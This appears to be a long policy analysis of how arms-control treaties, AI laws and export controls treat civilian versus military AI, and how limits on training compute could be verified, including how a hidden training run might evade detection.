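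An early proposal had an explicit exemption for civilian AI. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), submitted by Argentina and ten other states, would have banned the development and use of weapons designed to attack outside meaningful human control, if their use also breached the law of war or "the dictates of public conscience". Article 1 added that the protocol should not hold back the peaceful use of new technologies such as AI, and called access to it an "inherent right of every State". Like Article X of the biological convention, this clause treats civilian technology as something countries are entitled to share in. Others probably raised the subject too, since *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand, 2023), a survey for the UN's disarmament research institute, has a separate heading for peaceful uses of AI.

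A ban on a kind of weapon needs a civilian research exemption less than a ban on germs does. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, described the weapon as an integrated combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". An image-recognition model on a hospital server includes no weapon, so it falls outside the definition and needs no exemption. An inspector who found the same model inside an armed drone could point to the drone itself, whereas visitors to the Soviet vaccine institutes had no such physical object to point to.

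The only exemption in that draft was for armed forces. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep or acquire some for training and for developing countermeasures, but "only in the minimum quantity necessary", and had to destroy them afterwards. This is much narrower than the biological convention's exemption for "protective" purposes, because it covers only two uses and ends when they do. But a limit on quantity does little to restrict software, because an army that keeps one copy of a targeting program for training can load it onto a thousand drones.

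The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, seems to have deleted the clause in September 2026, during the group's last session. He removed a paragraph that Austria's delegate described as covering "manufacturing and other issues". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he said some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. If it was the same paragraph, the deletion removed both the ban on making unlawful weapons and the limit on keeping them.

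The final report also omits earlier references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The agreed text deals mainly with how armies use these weapons, although some of its risk-reduction measures apply earlier in a weapon's life.

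In den Bosch stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered wording based on the purpose a system was designed for, or on its primary function, but did not adopt it. A government therefore cannot escape the definition by calling an armed drone a surveillance aircraft.

Turkey's delegate spoke next and was the clearest about research. The United Nations transcript of that meeting records Turkey's understanding that nothing in the report affected states' ability to pursue "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or required them to share source code or training data. This is one government's reading, and "legitimate" is as open to argument as "peaceful" is in the biological convention.

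By then 76 states, 70 of them members of the convention, supported negotiating binding rules. Russia told a preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

The members met for a week in November to decide what to do next. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two o'clock on the last morning, the proposal had been weakened to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone from the text by half past three. On 21 November the members agreed to "elaborate,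 by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it will be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) likewise attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Governments will draft rules on autonomous weapons, but they have not agreed that the rules will ban anything. Until they do, nobody can say how much civilian research an exemption would have to protect.

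### Rules for armed forces

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. It is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it say their armed forces should, among other things, review new systems for legality, test them, and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. It covers both weapons and software that advises commanders.

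The declaration classifies AI by who uses it, so if an army and a bank buy the same model, the principles apply only to the army. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define military AI in nearly the same way, as systems "developed, operated, or utilized by nation-state military institutions". They also describe defence contractors forming partnerships with AI companies to build military applications on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Under their definition, a commercial model can become military AI when it is sold to a military, even if the model doesn't change. A limit on military AI would then apply to such a model only after a company had built it as a civilian product.

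The best-known understanding on AI between the United States and China is narrower still. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement rules out one use of AI but does not limit its development.

### Civilian laws that leave out defence

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law any large market has passed. Article 2 excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved. Because the exemption depends on purpose, it covers a private contractor's targeting software as well as a defence ministry's.

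The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption. A system sold to both armies and hospitals has to meet the Act's requirements, and a system made for soldiers becomes subject to the Act if the police start using it. According to the preamble, military AI is exempt because national security is the member states' own responsibility and public international law is the better framework for it. Geneva is the forum for writing such law on autonomous weapons, but governments there have not yet agreed to negotiate.

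The Council of Europe, a human rights body with more members than the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. Countries that join do not have to apply the treaty to national security work either, but that work must still respect international law, including human rights. They also decide whether to apply the treaty's duties to private companies directly or to deal with those companies by other means.

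The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 and limited both to the non-military domain. The dialogue is a discussion forum that imposes no duties, so excluding military AI from it does not exempt armed forces from any rule. But it means that governments discuss the same companies' models in separate meetings, depending on whether the customer is military.

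### Research before release

The European laws also exempt most research. The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, although this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A separate clause exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. The Council of Europe's treaty does not cover research on systems "not yet made available for use", unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

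These clauses make sense in product safety law. A faulty toaster is harmless until someone uses it, and inspecting every prototype would waste inspectors' time. The reasoning fits frontier AI less well, because a developer can use a model internally, for example to help build the next one, long before releasing it to customers.

The Act partly deals with this through a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which may be during training, and must assess risks that arise from the model's development. But the preamble suggests that a model used only for internal processes may not count as being on the market, provided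 that it is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that kept its best model to itself could therefore argue that most of the Act did not apply to it.

California went further in September 2025 with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

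10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁵ = 10 times the European level

Developers above that level with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law therefore covers models that nobody outside the company has used. Its definition of catastrophic risk does exempt the lawful activity of the federal government.

### Two plans for international limits

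*International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. A country would earn its certificate by holding its AI developers to agreed standards. To enforce the scheme, members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips.

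The plan proposed by Trager and colleagues exempts military AI, so its first distinction is who uses the AI. It is partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose founding treaty exempts military, customs and police aircraft. Exempting military AI makes it easier for governments to join, since they don't have to open their defence laboratories to inspection. A military exemption has worked for aviation because an air force that ignores civil safety rules mostly endangers its own crews. A badly controlled AI model in a defence ministry could do harm far beyond the ministry, and if the ministry trained the same model that a certified company was forbidden to train, certification would have achieved little.

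*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains no such exception. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, limits AI training by the amount of computation used. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects AI far more capable than humans to cause human extinction unless people first learn to control it.

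| Training compute for a new model | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, with declaration and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of an existing model. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored site. The ban on training new models starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, so it would prohibit training that the EU now allows under supervision.

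The draft lets people keep using today's AI, and the treaty's governing body could permit larger training runs in fields it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars. Purpose can therefore justify an exception to the ban, whereas in the biological convention it is part of the definition of what is banned. Inspectors would only have to show that a training run was too large, and the developer would need permission beforehand.

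The draft also goes further than either weapons convention by banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues need that rule because a compute limit becomes less effective as training methods improve. If researchers find a way to train an equally capable model with a hundredth of the computation, a model that once required an illegal training run could be trained below the threshold. But banning some research again raises the question of what an experiment is for. A method that makes training cheaper helps a hospital with a small budget as well as a company trying to build superintelligence, and the Dutch courts' difficulties with Fouchier's bird-flu paper suggest that scientists and officials would often disagree about the purpose of the research.

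### Chips and model weights

American export controls sort AI chips mainly by performance. Since October 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send the most powerful ones to China, and the Commerce Department tightened the limits a year later. A chip below the top performance level is exempt if its maker did not design or market it for data centres, which lets through most consumer gaming cards. Officials can check a chip's performance and how it was designed and marketed without asking what the buyer plans to do with it.

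Purpose matters more once an exporter applies for a licence. In January 2026 the department stopped presuming it would refuse sales to China of some chips below the top rank, such as Nvidia's H200, and began to judge applications case by case. Sellers must show that the buyer will not use the chips for military purposes, and they cannot sell more than a cap tied to US sales. This combines the types-and-quantities test with a promise from the buyer, and export officials have long seen such promises turn out to be false.

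For a few months in 2025, the United States also had a Biden administration rule on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule, issued that January, would have required licences to export the weights of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It exempted weights that developers had published. It also let buyers in most countries order up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips without a licence, and the White House said that many such orders came from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

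In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It left exporters with a catch-all warning that they may need a licence if they know their chips will be used to train models for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in countries such as China.

The exemption for published weights follows a long-standing practice in export law, which generally does not restrict information once it is public. This makes sense for a scientific paper, since a reader still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to use it. But anyone with enough chips can run published weights the same day, and the developer cannot take them back. The exemption also covers the opposite period from the AI Act's exemption for research. European law mostly does not apply to a model until its release, while an American rule on weights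 would have stopped applying once the developer released them to everybody.

### The calls of 2026 to pace frontier development

The proposals that AI companies' staff made in 2026 have no significant civilian exemption, because they aim to slow down commercial laboratories. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" AI development carried out by AI.

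In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block dangerous training. A laboratory would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

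Whether the waiting period applies to a model depends on the model's measured capability, and it applies at the stage that the European laws mostly exempt. Capability is closer to what people fear than the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and a developer can't avoid a capability threshold by training more efficiently. But capability can't be measured before a model exists, so a government can use it to regulate what a company does with a finished model, but has to rely on compute or a forecast to stop the training.

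### How the rules would treat one model

| Rule or proposal | Sorts mainly by | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva report on autonomous weapons | Capability of the weapon | AI that is not part of a weapon |
| 2023 military declaration | User | Everyone except armed forces |
| EU AI Act | Purpose, then compute | Exclusively military use; most research before release |
| Council of Europe treaty | Purpose | National defence; most research before release |
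| UN dialogue | Purpose | Military AI |
| California's 2025 law | Compute | Smaller models; lawful federal activity |
| Trager and colleagues | User | Military AI |
| Scher and colleagues | Compute | Smaller training runs; approved fields |
| US chip controls | Chip performance, then buyer and purpose | Slower chips; most gaming cards |
| Amodei's plan | Capability | Developers behind the frontier |

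Suppose a European defence ministry trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips it already owns, to plan military supplies. The AI Act would not apply, because the purpose is exclusively military, and neither would the Council of Europe's treaty. The Geneva text would not apply either, since the model is not part of a weapon. If the country had endorsed the 2023 declaration, that text would call for the ministry to test the model and review its legality. Trager's organisation would have no jurisdiction. Of the international texts in the table, only the draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid the training run, and no government has adopted it.

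## Could a banned AI project hide inside civilian development?

A developer that wanted to break a limit on AI training could build a secret data centre or hide the banned run in an ordinary one, where most of the work is lawful. States have used both methods to hide weapons programmes. Syria kept munitions at sites it never declared, while the Soviet Union and Iraq worked on weapons in plants they could explain as civilian. How well either method would work for AI depends mainly on how much computing power the banned project needs.

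### Why inspectors might learn too little or too much

Vaynman and Volpe, whose theory of dual-use technology puts drones and cyber weapons in a "dead zone" for arms control, expect AI to end up there too. They think distinguishability will be low, because any sign that a system is military will probably lie deep in its source code, so inspectors would need to see the code. They also think integration will be high, because armed forces and companies are building AI into so many other systems. A government might therefore fear that even a brief look at one algorithm would reveal weaknesses in other systems.

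They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of development or possession, but accept that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. By late November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on a rule of this kind, that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how the rule will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Behaviour can also be hard to check. A nerve agent leaves traces that a laboratory can find, but a missile strike looks much the same whether an officer or a program chose the target.

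Vaynman and Volpe's forecast for AI goes beyond the evidence for their theory. Their data leave out technologies that only make weapons work better, and they describe AI as mostly an enabling technology of that sort. Their forecast is also about agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI free. If a limit on training compute applied to everyone, inspectors would not have to distinguish military models from civilian ones. They would still have to enter data centres that hold military and commercial secrets, so that part of the objection would remain.

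### What a large data centre gives away

People who are more hopeful about verification usually start with the hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need a lot of electricity and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts around the clock. It cites a test in which software searching satellite images found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Only four of the sites were below 10 megawatts, so the cut-off is rough, and intelligence agencies may do better.

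There are also far more small data centres than large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A 0.1-megawatt data centre uses about as much power as an ordinary mid-sized business.

New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them, whereas Iraq bought from more than 200 foreign suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments that controlled these companies could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored building.

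Chips already sold are a bigger problem. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, which leaves 4.5 million untraced.

20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million chips not traced to a company

Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million untraced. But investigators who know a chip's owner do not necessarily know its location. Epoch's survey of the largest data centres had located only 15 per cent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

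### How long a banned run would take

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in practice, so a secret site with 10,000 of them would reach the limit in about a month.

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Now suppose that the owner of a lawful civilian centre with 100,000 chips diverts 5 per cent of them.

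5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁵ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁸) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The diversion takes twice as long, but the owner does not have to build or buy anything. Satellite images would show the same building, and the electricity bill would hardly change, because the chips would have been running anyway.

UNSCOM exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme by accounting for its supplies, and inspectors could try the same with computing. But Iraq could not account for 17 of its 39 tonnes of growth medium, a much larger gap than a hidden AI project would leave in computing records.

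17 ÷ 39 = 44% missing

Iraq had also bought far more growth medium than its hospitals could use, which made the purchase itself suspicious, whereas a large AI company has a believable use for every chip it can get. Inspectors looking for a 5 per cent diversion would need much better records than UNSCOM had. It would help them that chips do not get used up. An inspector can count them again next month, and each chip can do only a limited amount of work in a day.

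The difficulty also depends on where the limit is set. The strict training limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long it would take to reach three possible limits at the speed assumed above.

| Limit (FLOP) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
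| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

Inspectors could enforce the highest limit by watching only enormous sites, but that limit would allow training runs a thousand times larger than the lowest limit would. The lowest limit comes from the draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). A site with 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and satellites would probably miss a site that small. This helps explain why the draft would move even quite small clusters into monitored buildings.

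### Checking what known chips are doing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes compute accounting for large data centres. The operator would declare the jobs it ran, and inspectors would check that those jobs were real and accounted for everything the chips had done. The evidence could come from security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. It could also come from whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

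Governments could start using the human sources fairly soon, and in the weapons cases insiders revealed more than instruments did. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade the technical methods until engineers have done much more work on them. They also warn that small violations can fall within the margin of error, so they limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The 5 per cent diversion, which uses 5,000 chips for two months, is close to the smallest project they cover.

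Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip while it was idle, training a model or running a finished one. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work from a recording then caught all 188 test episodes in which training alternated with that work, typically within about three seconds. But if an operator corrupts the recording, the software can miss hidden training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording process.

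The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but false alarms at that frequency would be unmanageable across a large centre.

100,000 chips ÷ 8.8 hours = about 11,000 false alarms an hour

Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off alarms on thousands of chips together. Nobody yet knows how well this would work at full scale.

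Other researchers would rely more on reports from companies. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants AI companies to report regularly how much computing they devote to AI research, safety research and customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such reports, except plans to simply switch the chips off. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, think stronger auditing could keep the error in such figures at about 6 per cent, even under heavy pressure to cheat.

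If they mean 6 per cent of a company's total computing, the 5 per cent diversion would fall within the margin of error. The accounts would still be accurate enough to show a large change, such as a company cutting its research on more capable models from two-thirds of its computing to a fifth. They are therefore better suited to an agreement to slow companies down than to one that has to rule out a single secret run.

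A stricter agreement could forbid all training and let chips run only approved finished models, which engineers call inference. This might be easier to check, because a company could not hide a banned training run among lawful ones. But the rule would also stop a hospital from training a model to read its scans. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, cautions against putting most technical and political effort into this approach. Lui concedes that limits on training are arguably harder to verify, but they would let some training continue.

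*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology, and that with serious effort they could verify rules on data centres within a few years. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey of 1 December 2026 by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, judged that the technical tools were not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and using inspectors and satellites to check compliance. The two views are compatible, because the Oxford forecast depends on an effort that governments have not yet made.

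Better tools for monitoring declared chips will not find undeclared ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust, but it does not cover undeclared chips.

### How monitoring exposes secrets

Better monitoring can even make an agreement harder to reach, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Daley imagines that the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. To check the declarations, each side would want to know how many chips the other had, how they were connected and how busy they were. The same information would show how fast a country could gather computing power in a crisis and which sites did national-security work. Future AI might extract even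 more from the stored records.

A government that fears exposing its secrets will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves the other side less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would expose more secrets.

Daley compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, not on seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors.

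Daley proposes "filterability" as a partial remedy. Under this approach, monitoring equipment should separate the fact inspectors need from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what information leaves the building. This resembles managed access, but it would depend less on the host's cooperation, which Kelly found lacking in Russia.

Chinese experts have shown interest in similar methods. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Daley accepts that such a proof can limit what it discloses, but thinks no one has shown that a whole monitoring system could do so against a hostile state. Governments would also still have to decide how much risk to accept, which cryptography can't settle. *US-China Verification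 of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses how the two countries could do this research in a way that both trust.

The agreement Daley imagines would give warning of large training runs but would not cap them. Even an agreement this limited would appeal only to governments that doubt a short lead in AI would last. A country that expected to win a permanent advantage would have little reason to announce its next large training run.

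Diplomats have so far discussed more limited arrangements. In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China alert each other to AI incidents, but Beijing had not said whether it accepted (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts at least one or two years of work towards a mixture of expert channels and political oversight, rather than a single arms control treaty. Without inspections, such arrangements would have the same weakness as the yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, because a government could leave out whatever it wanted to hide.

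### Who would inspect, and who would accuse

The June 2026 Uppsala University study *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) looked at how past treaties handled these jobs. It covered 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

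For AI, the Uppsala researchers propose a new international body that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection by this body, so no government would have to make an accusation, reveal its sources or risk offending a powerful friend of the accused. This is a serious attempt to overcome the reluctance that has left the chemical convention's challenge inspections unused.

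However, the study counts what negotiators agreed to, which is weaker evidence about what worked. Governments would also have to agree on how unusual the activity must be to trigger an inspection. A low threshold would send inspectors to investigate broken equipment, while a high one would miss a 5 per cent diversion. A government that expected to be caught would have a strong incentive to argue for the high threshold.

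*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from five arrangements, including the biological and chemical weapons conventions and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It concludes that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who can keep up with the field, and benefits that give countries a reason to join.

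Fujimoto and Benz overstate how clearly their cases support the need for verification. They say the power to order challenge inspections has been crucial to the chemical convention's effectiveness, although no member has ever used it. In Iran, an opposition group exposed the secret nuclear work in 2002, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors confirmed the breach afterwards. Inspections also last only as long as governments allow them. Russia stopped American inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals, and Fujimoto and Benz note that the treaty expired in February 2026.

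The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, decides by consensus, and Russia has used this to hold up changes to the group's control lists, according to Wasil and colleagues. An AI agreement with the same rule could be stuck with an outdated compute limit.

### Where the weapons comparison breaks down

Biopreparat's vaccines were harmless, and the danger came from the weapons work at the same facilities. With AI, the civilian product itself may be dangerous. If an agreement aims to prevent models that people cannot control, a company could break it while openly building a better assistant for its customers. Inspectors could confirm that the project was entirely civilian without learning whether people could control the model.

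The Uppsala researchers contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with a computing cluster that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. A fermenter would be a fairer comparison than sarin, because it also has both civilian and weapons uses. But an inspector who found anthrax in a fermenter at Al Hakam would have known what it was, whereas a new model's abilities may be unclear even to the people who trained it.

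A trained model is also a file, which its owner can easily copy. No inspector could be sure that a government had deleted every copy, whereas the OPCW could verify that other countries had destroyed the 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents Syria declared. Inspectors can therefore account for chips but not for the models trained on them, which makes early detection much more important than it was with weapons plants. Iraq made its first admission more than four years after the ceasefire, and the UN could still demolish the factory. Daley points out that if monitors detect a banned training run only after someone has copied the model, they have provided information but no warning.

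Compute limits also become less effective as training methods improve. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, the 29-day run in the example would take about three days and fall well below the limit. A developer can also make an existing model more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers, which requires no new training run and so leaves none to declare.

An agreement could try to slow these improvements by restricting research, but researchers need much less hardware than developers do. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half required less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Some ideas work only at large scale, though, and tests of those would be easier to notice.

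Scher lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research and ranks whistleblowers first for detecting secret projects. The model is the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Scher adds that asylum for a whistleblower's family could also help. Defectors and whistleblowers exposed the Biopreparat and Novichok weapons programmes, which supports this ranking. But AI systems may soon do most AI research, so a secret project could need fewer people and have fewer potential informants.

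Fujimoto and Benz add that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. An agreement between governments would therefore depend on companies whose main product it restricted. Chemical companies accepted inspectors partly because the convention protected their trade, and AI companies would need a comparable reason to accept them. AI companies could also hire the inspectors away. According to the Uppsala researchers, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But company employees can probably speak more freely than Soviet weapons scientists could, and more than 1,100 of them signed the July letter on pacing AI.

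### A purpose test, a quantity limit or a capability test

An agreement could copy the general-purpose criterion and ban AI made for certain purposes, whatever the method. Civilian developers could continue their work, and the ban would cover techniques that nobody has invented yet. But the same model can serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose, so a developer could truthfully describe only the permitted one. The types-and-quantities test, which supporters can cite as the solution to this problem for chemicals, would help little with AI because a civilian company can justify almost any amount of computing. A purpose test works better where the software is built into another product, such as an armed drone, or where investigators already have evidence of what the developer intended.

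A limit on computation avoids arguments about intentions, and inspectors can apply it before a model exists. Critics object that computation is a poor measure of danger. A limit could forbid a large, harmless weather model while allowing a smaller model that helps people attack computer networks. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model stayed below a limit does not show that the limit addresses the risk. An agreement could best answer this objection by licensing large projects in safe fields and lowering the limit as methods improve. However, each reduction would extend the rule to smaller sites, which inspectors are least likely to find.

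A capability test measures the danger more directly, but examiners need a model to test, and they may miss some of its abilities. Under an earlier missile treaty, inspectors could tell two outwardly identical Soviet missiles apart by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts would all accept. Defenders of capability tests can answer that examiners could test a model at intervals during training, and the developer would stop if it reached an agreed warning level. Examiners could still miss some abilities, but they would have several chances to notice them before the model was released.

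The three tests could be used in sequence. A quantity limit would determine which training runs inspectors examined, capability tests would determine which of those could continue, and a purpose rule would govern what customers did with the finished model. Someone outside the company would have to check each stage because, as the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes, self-reporting is no substitute for external oversight. The sequence starts with a declaration, so a developer training a model at a secret site would avoid all three tests until someone discovered or disclosed the site.
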